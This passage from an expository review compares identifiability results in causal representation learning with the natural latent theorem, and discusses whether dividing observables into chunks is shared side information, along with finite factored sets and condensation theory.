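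The learner must know which readings make up each view and how many latent variables each set of views shares, but does not need to know what those variables are. Each view must also determine all the latent variables that affect it, so the basic theorem does not allow for noise.

In a simulation of the four-view example with independent latent variables, the learned representations explained almost all the variation in the shared variables and almost none in the others. Yao and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of images that differed in some factors, and scored how well each learned coordinate corresponded to a single factor, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored 0.42 on one set of images and 0.30 on another, which is far from full separation but clearly better than an earlier method's 0.11 and 0.09.

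*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested the method on real equipment, an existing tunnel that contains a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The five true latent variables were the brightness settings of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers divided 60,000 observations into four views and told the method which variables each pair of views shared.

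The method recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, even though the light sensors did not satisfy the theorem's invertibility condition. It failed to recover either filter angle from the camera and the sensor for that angle, although each sensor tracked its angle almost perfectly. A network of the same design could recover the angles from the pictures when trained on the true angles, so the pictures contained enough information to do so.

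The method did no better on simulated data without noise, so measurement noise alone can't explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues think the cause is probably a combination of violated assumptions and training difficulties. Correct views are therefore not enough in practice, even on a simple system.

### Recovering individual variables from partly shared views

A block that mixes several variables may be hard to interpret, so later work has tried to separate the variables within it. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Biomedical Observations*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) give each type of measurement its own latent variables, as Morioka and Hyvärinen do, but do not assume the pairwise form. They first recover each type's latent variables as a block, which requires the block to have enough influence on the other measurements. They then separate the variables within each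 block by assuming that the true model has as few causal links between blocks as possible.

Morioka and Hyvärinen's 2023 preprint states its main theorem for a more general φ and treats exponential families, a standard class of distributions, as a special case, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as limited to that class. The pairwise form is still a restriction, which Sun and colleagues avoid. In health records that included sleep and body measurements, Sun and colleagues found relationships that agreed with earlier medical research.

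In *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) recover individual latent variables from partly shared views. A view may have more readings than latent variables, as pictures usually do. Their result requires a sparse causal graph in which shared variables may influence view-specific ones, but not the reverse. For every view, there must also be another such that no view shares latent variables with both. The four-view example fails this last condition because variables 1 and 2 reach every view.

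Benhamza and colleagues add a component that estimates which latent variables the views share, so the learner does not need this information in advance. The learner still receives the readings already divided into views.

| Work | Which latent variables reach which readings | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Morioka and Hyvärinen | Each reaches one known group | Individual variables |
| Gresele and colleagues | All reach every view | Individual variables, with noise unless one view is noiseless |
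| Yao and colleagues | Each view has its own subset, and the learner knows how many variables each set of views shares | Shared blocks |
| Sun and colleagues | Each directly reaches one type of measurement | Individual variables |
| Benhamza and colleagues | Each view has its own subset, and the method estimates the overlap | Individual variables |

### When the groups or views are wrong

All these theorems assume that the division of the readings is correct. Merging two correct groups keeps the model true but can remove the information that makes it identifiable. In Morioka and Hyvärinen's simulations, merging the first two groups would produce a group of 20 latent variables with only ten outside it, so the graph condition would fail. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that a learner could separate those 20. It could still apply to the third group, whose links to the other variables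 would not change.

Splitting a correct group can make recovery impossible. Suppose the camera's two readings are s1 + s2 and s1 − s2, and someone puts them in different groups, each with one of the instrument's readings. Size is half the sum of the camera's two readings, but each of G-CaRL's networks receives only one of them, so no network can compute size exactly, however much data it has.

The effect of a small leak between groups, such as a disc's temperature slightly affecting the camera, is harder to predict. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) shows that some identifiability results fail after arbitrarily small departures from their assumptions. It also proves a robust result, but only for independent latent variables and functions that nearly preserve small distances, so it does not settle the question for the grouping theorem, where the latent variables depend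 on one another.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies mismatched views, in which images are paired with captions that omit some facts and get others wrong. For example, a caption may describe a large black cat as a red cat, omitting its size and changing its colour. If captions throughout the data always omit size and sometimes change colour at random, the best representation under the paper's training objective depends only on the remaining variables, such as shape.

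Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not recover size or colour. The guarantee for shape is also weaker than the one Yao and colleagues give for shared blocks. The representation distinguishes nearby values of the retained variables, but two widely separated values may have the same representation.

Cai and colleagues simulated ten latent variables and varied how many the captions described. When the variables were independent, the learned representation predicted the described ones almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the variables were dependent, the representation partly predicted some omitted ones from those it retained.

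Omitting a variable can also be useful. One simulation changed the distribution of two latent variables after training, and representations that had left out suitable variables classified the new data better. Caption writers therefore have some control over which latent variables the learner recovers, even if the images stay the same.

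## Whether the factorization is the same side information

A critic of the natural latent theorem could point to the results on groups and views and argue as follows:

1. Without a division of the data into parts, neither theory makes latent variables unique.
2. With a division, both theories can.
3. In both theories someone supplies the division, and the learner does not infer it.
4. The division is therefore the same side information in both.

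Side information is anything a learner receives, beyond the joint distribution of the observables, that helps make latent variables identifiable. The term is common in work on auxiliary variables. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), for example, lists time segments, class labels and experimental conditions as side information.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Wentworth and Lorell's paper cites five works, none on causal representation learning. The nearest published objection is in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's earlier work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence. They object that all his definitions rely on some factorization of a system into variables, and that copying variables, merging them or rotating the axes can change the result. They call it speculative that most practical settings have one right choice of variables,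 and they know of no good theory for finding it. They also mention disentangled representation learning as a related field, but don't connect their objection to its impossibility results. The step from their objection to the four-line argument has no published source, and neither do the worked examples that test it here.

### Whether uniqueness requires a division

In natural latent theory, the factorization of observables does supply the structure that makes latent variables identifiable, because if there is only one chunk, every function of it counts as a natural latent. In the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader suggested that one observable might be enough and was told that the proof needs at least two.

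In causal representation learning, the premise that latent variables are identifiable only with side information is too strong. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that independent latent variables can be identifiable without any auxiliary variable if f, the function that produces the observations, has a suitably sparse structure. This restriction helps even when f is linear and the latent variables are normally distributed, a case researchers had thought unsolvable. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a recent review, describes some results that rely on restricting the model and others that rely on variation between environments.

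The critic has a partial reply here, because sparsity presupposes that the readings are already separate. An older result for two latent variables shows that if f preserves angles, the variables can be recovered up to a rotation. This doesn't require a list of separate readings, but it does require angles between observations, which an arbitrary recoding would destroy.

Labels also involve a division, because a picture and its workshop label are two parts of a larger record and the learner must know which part is the label. Film frames and pictures taken before and after an intervention are also separate parts of a record. A weaker version of the premise therefore holds. Neither theory establishes uniqueness from a distribution alone, and each of these remedies relies on structure in the record that an arbitrary recoding could destroy.

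### What a division contributes

Dividing the observables into parts does not by itself make latent variables identifiable. Locatello and colleagues trained their models on images, and an image's list of pixel values is already a factorization of the observables. Their impossibility theorem still applies, because f may mix every latent variable into every pixel. Grouping the readings helps Morioka and Hyvärinen only because they also assume that each group depends on its own latent variables. Likewise, dividing the observables into chunks helps only because a natural latent must satisfy mediation and redundancy over those chunks.

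Once a theory has a condition of this sort, the division reduces the number of recodings that leave the problem unchanged. For example, a record of four binary digits has 16 possible outcomes, and there are about 21 trillion ways to recode them. If the first two digits form one chunk and the last two form another, only 576 of these ways recode each chunk separately.

Recoding each part separately does not change which latent variables the natural latent theorem, the grouping theorem or the theorem on shared blocks identifies. For the last two theorems, the recoding must be smooth, and it then changes only the unknown functions. Recodings that mix the parts can change the result in all three. To this extent, the critic is right that the division into parts plays the same role in both theories.

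### The same groups, incompatible conditions

The conditions attached to the division are another matter. In fact, the grouping theorem cannot apply to groups that have an exact natural latent.

In Morioka and Hyvärinen's model, the terms that link different groups make some combinations of values more or less likely but never impossible, so any possible value of one group can occur with any possible value of another. A variable that every group determines exactly must therefore be constant. A constant mediates only if the groups are independent, and the grouping theorem requires them to be dependent. So no exact natural latent exists over the groups, although there may be an approximate one.

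Views are a closer match to the factorization. In the theorem by Yao and colleagues on views that share only some latent variables, each view determines every latent variable that affects it. The block of shared variables is therefore redundant, meaning that any single view determines it. The block is a natural latent if the views are also independent given the block.

In their four-view example, views 1 and 2 share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while variable 4 affects only view 1 and variable 6 only view 2. If variables 4 and 6 are independent given the shared variables, the shared block is the natural latent over the two views. If variable 4 directly influences variable 6, the learner can still recover the block, but the block no longer explains all the dependence between the views. The block is then the largest variable that both views determine, which Gács and Körner studied, and no exact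 natural latent exists.

A division of the observables therefore makes uniqueness possible in both theories, but each also requires something different. Any two natural latents over the same chunks are equivalent, so uniqueness is automatic, but one must still show that a natural latent exists. Causal representation learning assumes that the latent variables exist and needs extra conditions to make them unique.

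### Removing the chunks

Another possible explanation is that the natural latent theorem avoids the impossibility results only because Wentworth and Lorell use a looser standard of sameness, and that the chunks matter little. We can test this by keeping the looser standard and removing the chunks.

Let a1, a2, b, c and d be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (a1, a2, b) and X2 = (a1, a2, c). The pair (a1, a2) is an exact natural latent because X1 and X2 both contain it and are independent given it.

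If the same data are presented as a single variable, every way of sorting the 16 combinations of a1, a2, b and c into groups is a natural latent, as with the undivided valley record. No two of these 10,480,142,147 sortings determine each other, so the modest target does not make the latent unique on its own.

In causal representation learning, when f is invertible, any two complete lists of latent variables determine each other. The complete list is therefore unique in the looser sense without any division of the observables, which seems to be a counterexample. But this list contains exactly the same information as the observation. A concept such as temperature is useful because it omits nearly everything about the gas, and the complete list doesn't determine what to omit.

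### Asking for separate coordinates

The reverse test keeps the chunks and asks for more than the theorem promises, namely the separate variables a1 and a2.

Let s be 1 if a1 and a2 differ and 0 if they match. The pair (a1, s) contains the same information as (a1, a2), and so does (a2, s). Each of these three pairs consists of two independent fair bits, and each is a natural latent over X1 and X2. Under the theorem, all three count as the same latent variable with four values, so the theorem does not determine the separate coordinates uniquely.

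This is why the mixing map in the impossibility theorem by Locatello and colleagues is not a problem for the natural latent. Suppose two cameras photograph each disc without noise, against backgrounds that are independent of each other and of the disc. The natural latent over the two pictures is the pair of size and brightness. The mixing map blends the two reversibly, so the blended pair is the same natural latent.

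The map does cause trouble when applied to the observables. If X1 and X2 are each a single reading, blending them produces new chunks, which may have a different natural latent or none. The freedom in the impossibility theorem therefore remains, but it is in the choice of chunks rather than the choice of latent variables.

The modest target also has a drawback. Erik and colleagues consider a rotating gear with a speed and a temperature. One system might track the two separately, and another might track a weighted sum of them. They point out that Wentworth's mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and does not break it into smaller abstractions. If each half of the gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, the natural latent over the halves is the speed and temperature together. Yet people have separate words for speed and temperature, and a translator would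 need to match each word.

Computation poses a further problem, because some invertible functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers rely on such functions. Erik and colleagues note that the input and output of such a function share as much information as possible, although someone who has only the output can do little with it. Alice's and Bob's latent variables might be related in this way, in which case the theorem would count them as the same even though Bob could not translate one into the other in practice.

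### Adding a third chunk

Adding chunks can separate the coordinates. Let X3 = (a1, d). The natural latent over X1 and X3 is a1 alone, because it is the only bit they share. The blended variable s is no longer an equally good choice, since X3 contains no information about it.

This resembles giving a learner more views. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, explains that each added view can shrink the set of shared latent variables, so the learner can identify them more precisely. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier method that shrinks this set to a single variable. With three latent variables, it uses three extra views, each of which changes a different variable. Any two of these views share exactly one unchanged variable, so comparing the views in pairs isolates all three.

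The parallel is limited, because X1, X2 and X3 together have no exact natural latent. The bit a1 is the most that can be determined from each of the three, but it does not explain why X1 and X2 also agree about a2. The theorem on shared blocks does not require the shared variable to explain all the agreement between views, so in a similar case with continuous variables it would still recover the variable common to all three.

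The theories also differ on whether the remainder can be identified once a1 is known. Under a rule given by Yao and colleagues, a learner that has identified a block and a smaller block inside it can also identify the remainder, provided the remainder is independent of the smaller block. In the bit example, the remainder should be a2. But s is also independent of a1 and also completes the pair, so the rule has no counterpart here.

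Smoothness accounts for the difference, at least when the remainder is a single continuous variable. Suppose a learner has found the pair of size and brightness, and a light meter has isolated brightness. The learner needs a variable that is independent of brightness and, together with brightness, determines the pair. One candidate equals size for bright discs and minus size for dim ones, with both measured from their averages. It meets both requirements but jumps as brightness passes its average. A smooth alternative can only stretch or reverse the scale of size, in the same way at every brightness. Causal representation learning usually excludes the jump by assumption, whereas the natural latent theory allows every invertible recoding.

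In the bit example, adding a fourth chunk X4 = (a2, e), where e is another independent bit, would identify a2, because a2 is the natural latent over X1 and X4. If the fourth chunk were (s, e) instead, the latent would be s. More chunks give finer identification, but their contents determine which coordinates the observer gets.

### What has to be independent

The theories also use independence in opposite directions. With an auxiliary variable u, a recorded variable makes the hidden ones independent:

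p(s1, …, sn | u) = p(s1 | u) × … × p(sn | u)

With a natural latent N, a hidden variable makes the recorded ones independent:

P(X1, X2 | N) = P(X1 | N) × P(X2 | N)

The auxiliary variable does not have to affect every latent variable. In *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), some latent variables are independent outright, and only the others depend on u. A natural latent, by contrast, has to account for all the dependence between the chunks.

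One division can therefore give different answers in the two theories. In the example of discs from two workshops, let the picture be one chunk and the workshop label the other. If the workshops supply equal numbers of pictures, the picture and label share about 0.13 bits of information. A learner can recover the distance of the disc's size from the average by comparing the workshops. This distance is an exact mediator, because the label adds no information about the picture once the distance is known. But the distance is not redundant, because the label does not determine it. Discs of every size come from both workshops, so only a constant is redundant. A constant cannot mediate between a picture and label that share information, so no exact natural latent exists.

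Time order gives a similar contrast. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system whose next state depends only on its present one. If part of the state almost certainly stays the same over many steps while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, the part that lasts is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. In the film of the discs, neither variable lasts. Even size, the slower one, has a correlation of only about 0.005 after 50 frames. A learner can still recover both variables, because their correlations decay at different rates. Auxiliary variables and time order can thus make latent variables identifiable even when statistical dependence is weak, whereas a useful natural latent needs something that each chunk very nearly determines.

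### Finding a cause and defining a variable

Causal representation learning assumes that certain latent variables really produced the data, and its theorems give conditions under which a learner has found them. The natural latent theory does not make that assumption. In the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader was surprised to learn that the chunks need only be independent given the latent variable under the agent's own model, not in some objective sense, and the reply confirmed this.

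The theorems differ less than this suggests. Without its claim about real causes, the grouping theorem roughly states that there is at most one way, up to order and scale, to rewrite each group's readings so that the distribution has the required pairwise form. The uniqueness of natural latents has the same logical structure, since it also means that at most one description of a certain kind exists.

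The claim about real causes can be false. In the earlier example of sparsity, instruments that recorded the sum and difference of size and brightness would lead a learner to choose the blended variables. If the learner took these for the real causes, it could not discover the mistake from the readings. Some assumptions have testable consequences. For instance, the grouping model must be wrong if no rewriting gives the readings a pairwise form. But a rewriting with that form may not match the real causes.

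A natural latent cannot be mistaken in this way, because it is defined as whatever satisfies the two conditions. It also does not have to cause anything. If an observer records the majority result of three coins in both chunks, the majority can be the natural latent, even though it did not cause any coin to land as it did.

Anyone who has the chunks and their joint distribution can in principle check whether a proposed latent variable satisfies mediation and redundancy, but the distribution may be far too large to write down. Erik and colleagues quote Wentworth's estimate for a chair described as many small patches of wood, where the probability table grows exponentially with the number of patches. A hundred patches with ten states each would need 10^100 entries.

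The translation theorem also requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probability to every outcome. In the same discussion, Wentworth and Lorell's side acknowledged that the theorem is not always robust when the agents only approximately agree. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, is said to avoid this problem.

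### Who supplies the division

The theorems on groups and on related sets of data support the third premise. Morioka and Hyvärinen describe their grouping as "known a priori", and Yao and colleagues say it is standard to assume that the learner knows which sets belong together.

Yao and colleagues prove a further theorem in which the learner must be given the views and the number of latent variables behind each one, but not how many latent variables each set of views shares. The learner infers those numbers by choosing the solution with the most sharing. They acknowledge that finding the best solution is hard with limited data, and suggest treating the sizes of the shared blocks as settings to adjust.

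*I Don't Need u* (2021) challenges the premise more directly. It found that, across a range of data sets, neural network models with and without an auxiliary variable u scored about equally well on a measure based on correlations between latent coordinates. Yao and colleagues describe related work in which the model learns its own clusters and uses them in place of u.

These results show that a learner may not need a supplied label in practice, but they give no general guarantee. Hyvärinen and colleagues pointed out that a function of the observations cannot in general serve as the auxiliary variable. *I Don't Need u* attributes the consistency of its results to the models' built-in biases and leaves open when such models are identifiable. Those biases are also something added to the data, even if nobody stated them as assumptions.

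The natural latent theory also assumes a division of the observables. Its division into chunks cannot be false, though it may have no natural latent or an uninteresting one, whereas putting a camera's two readings in separate groups may make the grouping model false. Wentworth and Lorell can therefore choose a division more freely. They suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents, though the agents would still have to work out which words go with which parts.

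Alice and Bob can choose their chunks arbitrarily, but their chunks must match each other's. The grouping theorem doesn't have this requirement, but it does need a single learner's groups to match the way the data arose.

| | Auxiliary variable | Known groups | Several views | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the record | Observation and extra variable | Groups of readings | Simultaneous measurements | Chunks |
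| Main condition | Latent variables are independent given the extra variable | Each latent variable affects one group, with pairwise links between groups | Each view determines the latent variables that affect it | Chunks are independent given the latent variable, and each determines it |
| What is unique | Each latent variable, up to order and scale | Each latent variable, up to order and scale | The shared block, up to a smooth invertible map | The whole latent variable, up to any invertible recoding |
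| Can the division be false? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but a natural latent may not exist |

The natural latent's chunks are therefore most like views, less like groups, and least like an auxiliary variable. The factorization is the same side information in the sense that both theories need a division to limit the allowed recodings, but the division comes with different assumptions and yields different latent variables.

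### Whether the theorem smuggles in its answer

Wentworth and Lorell state the division openly in the body of the paper, so the accusation of smuggling doesn't fit. They flag the division as crucial and specify in the translation theorem that both agents must use the same two observables. Their conclusion repeats that the guarantee applies to agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world.

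The abstract is less clear, because it states that the agents agree on the distribution over some observables but omits the requirement that they divide those observables in the same way. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that agreement in prediction was enough. Morioka and Hyvärinen, by contrast, mention the grouping of variables in their title. Locatello and colleagues have asked researchers in their field to be explicit about built-in biases and supervision, including implicit supervision. By that standard, any summary of the natural latent theorem should include the requirement of a shared division.

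Causal representation learning has no settled way of counting such assumptions either. Morioka and Hyvärinen say that their method needs no supervision, not even weak supervision, although someone must specify which readings belong together. They treat this grouping as a constraint on how the latent variables produce the readings. A defender of natural latents could likewise call the chunks part of the problem's description rather than an extra input.

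How much this matters depends on what the theorem is used for. If two scientists already divide an experiment in the same way, the assumption is met, and they can use the theorem to work out which latent variables they can safely share. Wentworth and Lorell also ask why many different minds might arrive at the same concepts. They suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to represent the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the chunks. That argument applies to two minds only if they have the same chunks, or chunks with equivalent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can "agree (or converge)" on a division, so their answer to this question assumes part of the convergence they are trying to explain.

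## Attempts to derive the factorization instead of assuming it

If Alice and Bob could each derive a factorization from the data, they would not have to agree on one in advance. Several researchers have tried to derive variables or chunks this way, with starting points ranging from a bare list of outcomes to the pixels of a picture.

### The hidden input in causal inference

Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference starts with a collection of variables and their joint distribution, and can often be used to infer which variables influence which. It therefore seems to derive causes from correlations alone. In a 2021 talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant called this "cheating". In his view, much of the result depends on being "given a collection of variables", because Pearl's method uses "factorization data", or information about how to break the world into variables, as well as statistics.

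Critics make the same complaint about natural latents. One could try to fix the problem by discarding the original variables and considering every variable that can be defined on the outcomes. A variable sorts the outcomes into groups, so every partition of the outcome set counts as a variable. According to the transcript of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Pearl's method can't handle such a collection because too many of the partitions are exact functions of one another.

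Garrabrant replaces Pearl's causal graph with a finite factored set, which is a finite set together with a factorization of it. A factorization is a collection of partitions, called factors, each with at least two groups. Choosing one group from each factor must leave exactly one outcome. For example, the set of outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 has four factorizations. Three of them each combine two of these factors: the first digit, the second digit, and whether the digits match. The fourth has a single factor that separates all four outcomes.

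The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding equivalence for a successor theory, which covers deterministic and probabilistic relations at all levels of abstraction.

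### Two digits that reveal an order

Suppose the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. Let X be the first digit, Y the second, and Z the digit X xor Y, which is 1 if X and Y differ. X is 0 with probability 10%, and so is Z. Both are 0 only in the outcome 00, whose probability of 1% is the product of 10% and 10%. The probabilities of the other three combinations of X and Z also equal the corresponding products, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are dependent, because independence would give 00 a probability of 8.2% instead of 1%.

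Pearl's method finds no order here. X might influence Y, Y might influence X, or a third variable might influence both. Garrabrant's method treats Z as a variable on the same footing as X and Y, and finds that X comes before Y:

1. X and Z are independent, so take them to be orthogonal. Their histories then have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's or Z's. None is in Z's, so all of them are in Y's.
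3. X and Y together determine Z, so every factor in Z's history is in X's or Y's. None is in X's, so all of them are in Y's.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history and not in X's, so X's history is a proper part of Y's.

By the same reasoning, Z comes before Y. The method treats X and Z as basic and Y as derived from them, even though the outcomes are written as X followed by Y.

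Garrabrant hopes that this will help with an old puzzle about artificial concepts. In his version, an object has a colour, blue or green, and a digit, 0 or 1, which arise independently. "Grue" is the xor of the two. Colour then comes before grue, which would be a reason to regard colour as the more natural concept.

### Independence by coincidence

Garrabrant's method takes a finite set of distinguishable outcomes and a list of which variables are independent, and produces an order among variables. It doesn't usually produce a factorization of the outcomes. He thought factoring the outcomes directly was too restrictive, because they may not capture all of the underlying structure. Also, a set with a prime number of outcomes, such as five, can only be factored into a single factor. He therefore considers every larger factored set that could underlie the outcomes and accepts an order only if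 it holds in all of them.

In the first step of the proof, X and Z were independent under one distribution, whereas orthogonal variables are independent under every distribution that the factored set allows. Inferring that X and Z are orthogonal therefore assumes that their independence is not a coincidence of the specific probabilities in that distribution.

A uniform distribution violates this assumption. If each of the four outcomes has probability 25%, then X, Y and Z are independent in pairs. Z's history would have to lie within the combined histories of X and Y while sharing nothing with either, so it would be empty. But a variable that varies can't have an empty history. No factored set satisfies all three independences, so at least one must be a coincidence, and we can't tell which from the distribution. Dana's three fair coins have the same problem on a larger scale. Eight outcomes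 have 1,681 factorizations, and all of them fit a uniform distribution.

The method also fails on the valley with two weather stations, even though that distribution is not uniform. Rain in the west and rain in the east are each independent of whether the stations agree, so the method places west before east and also east before west. The most natural explanation is that both stations follow a weather front and each occasionally departs from it. The method rules this out because western rain and agreement both depend on the western station's departures, so their histories overlap even though the two are independent. They are independent only because the front is present on exactly half of days. If it were present on 60% of days, they would be dependent and the method would allow the model.

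Even if the method had found the right factors, they could not serve as chunks for a natural latent, because factors are independent and the only latent they would give is a constant. Useful chunks have to overlap, and knowing that the factors are a, b and c does not determine which chunks to use. They could be (a, b) and (a, c), for example, or (a, b) and (b, c).

Garrabrant's approach does not need the variables to be given, but it does need the set of possible outcomes to be given, and it needs independences that are not accidental. In 2021 he listed as future work whether a computer could always carry out the inference, and how to start from raw data with fewer assumptions.

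### A latent for every subset

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, starts with a list of given variables but doesn't require them to be sorted into chunks. It allows one latent for every non-empty subset of these variables, so three variables allow seven latents. Each latent's subset is called its scope. For each given variable, the latents whose scopes include it must together determine it completely.

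Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the fetched pile small whatever the guest asks. If two notebooks repeat the same material, the clerk fetches it twice for a guest whose questions match both. If one notebook contains everything, the clerk has to fetch all of it for every guest.

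The conditioned score measures the size of the pile in bits. For a set A of given variables, it is

score(A) = sum of H(L_J | all latents whose scopes strictly contain J), over every scope J that overlaps A

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a narrow notebook always has the broader ones too, and can use them to interpret it. The score for A is at least the joint entropy of the variables in A. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every A.

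Jan Kirchner works through a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Every word contains one bit about the topic and one bit of its own. The table shows how many bits each of four queries takes under three ways of storing this information.

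| Words in the query | Lowest possible cost | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing each word whole repeats the topic. Filing the topic under the wrong words also takes extra storage, because word 1 then needs its own copy. Only the version that files the topic under all three words is perfect.

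### Agreement between condensations

Eisenstat proved that for any two perfect condensations of the same given variables and any scope J, the latent at J and the latents whose scopes contain J together carry the same information in both condensations. The condensations may divide that information differently between the narrower and broader latents. An approximate version covers condensations whose scores are close to the minimum.

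In 2026 the uniqueness of natural latents turned out to be a special case of the condensation theorem. Let N and N′ be exact natural latents over the same chunks, with the chunks as the given variables. Assigning N to the full set of chunks, and each chunk's contents to that chunk alone, gives a perfect condensation. The same arrangement with N′ gives another. No set of chunks is broader than the full set, so the theorem implies that N and N′ determine each other.

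With two given variables and this way of filing, the amounts by which the scores exceed the minimum are familiar quantities:

score(X1) − H(X1) = H(N|X1)

score(X2) − H(X2) = H(N|X2)

score(X1, X2) − H(X1, X2) = I(X1; X2 | N) + H(N|X1, X2)

The first two are the redundancy errors. The third is the mediation error plus a term that is zero when N is redundant. A perfect condensation of two variables therefore exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. In the valley, storing the western weather under both stations would mean that a question about the east alone takes 1.47 bits to answer, although the answer contains only one bit.

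Condensation removes the need to choose one grouping. In Dana's record (a, b, a, c), the perfect condensation assigns a to positions 1 and 3, b to position 2 and c to position 4. If someone later splits the positions into two chunks, the natural latent consists of the latents assigned to positions in both chunks. The same condensation therefore gives the natural latent for all seven ways of making that split.

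Eli's record of the same coins is (b, a, b, c), and its perfect condensation assigns b to positions 1 and 3. Dana and Eli have each condensed their data perfectly, but the agreement theorem doesn't apply because they started with different given variables. Recoding still matters as much as before, though regrouping no longer does.

Perfect condensations also often don't exist, and Demski notes that for some variables even a nearly perfect one is impossible. One obstacle is synergy, as in Dana's other record, which consisted of b, whether a and b differ, c, and whether a and c differ. Any two of these digits are independent, so no latent can be read from both. Storing the four digits separately takes four bits, although the record contains only three bits of information.

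### Given variables as questions

According to Demski, Eisenstat chose the term "given variables" over "observable variables" because "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them". The given variables need not be directly observable and can be concepts that an agent already has. The underlying space of possibilities represents reality before anyone has divided it into variables.

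Demski prefers to think of the given variables as questions of interest. The choice of variables then has a reason that could not come from the probabilities, and two people can choose differently without either being mistaken about the facts. For example, a farmer with fields on both sides of a valley wants to know whether it will rain in the west and whether it will rain in the east, while a broadcaster deciding whether one forecast will do for the whole valley wants to know whether the two sides agree.

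The drawback is that agreement between agents now depends on shared interests, or at least shared questions. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski says the theory aims to show that agents who agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share many abstract concepts. The agents need to agree that the variables exist, but not on every question about them. This requires less than sharing a full division of experience, but the theory does not explain how agents come to agree that the variables exist.

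Algorithmic condensation, one version of the theory, again depends on grouping. It replaces random variables with particular strings and measures their length in whole symbols. Recording a single coin flip takes at least one binary digit, however biased the coin is, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. The bias becomes a useful latent only if each given string contains several flips. Demski calls this a blemish and suggests allowing symbols to have different lengths, so that a likely result could take less than one bit.

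Kirchner's experiments show how much the given variables matter. They used positions in a passage of text as the given variables and features from the internal activity of language models as candidate latents, then tested whether these latents improved the score. On the first eight words of children's stories, one method found a feature for "once upon a time there was a", a phrase that often occupies the same positions. On random twelve-token passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each token separately. Kirchner's explanation is that ordinary text does have shared concepts, but they aren't tied to fixed positions such as the seventh or eighth, so grammatical units such as noun phrases might be better given variables. The experiments compared scores and did not test the agreement theorem.

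Eisenstat has since looked for looser conditions that would still give agreement. One example in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) has many dice with unknown biases, where each given variable is the sum of the rolls of two dice. If every die contributes to enough sums, its bias can serve as a latent whose scope is those sums. Eisenstat doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene will generally fit the present conditions. One difficulty is that a tree's overall shape should be recoverable without looking at any particular branch, which works only if the branches are much smaller than the tree.

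A possible modification would consider how well the observed points cover a region, as well as how many there are. But this requires distances between the given variables as a further input. Eisenstat says it would be more satisfying if the choice of such a relation were itself approximately unique.

### Searching for the groups

Statisticians have had some success at the more modest task of grouping variables they already have. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) gives a procedure that finds separate sets of measured variables, each with a single hidden common cause, and then removes variables with other sources of dependence. The user does not have to specify the number of hidden causes.

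Suppose six test scores form two sets of three, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and 0.1 between sets. Joining every pair with a correlation above 0.3 produces two separate triangles, one for each hidden ability. *Structure Learning of Latent Factors via Clique Search on Correlation Thresholded Graphs* (2022) develops this idea for sets that may overlap. The method requires a threshold that separates pairs of variables with a common factor from pairs without one. Every factor must also have at least one variable that measures it alone. Some earlier methods needed three or four such variables per factor.

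These methods derive the groups from the joint distribution, so a person does not always have to supply them. But the methods take the test scores as given. Replacing the six scores with six blends of all of them would change the correlations, and the two triangles could disappear.

Rimon, the commenter who separated finding chunks from finding latents, also sketched a more ambitious search, in which a program would try every way of chunking every subset of the data, look for a natural latent each time, and keep the most useful results. Rimon wondered whether agents might converge on such a search because it serves their goals. The search would be enormous, since a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 5 × 10^235 divisions into two chunks, before counting those that leave some pixels out.

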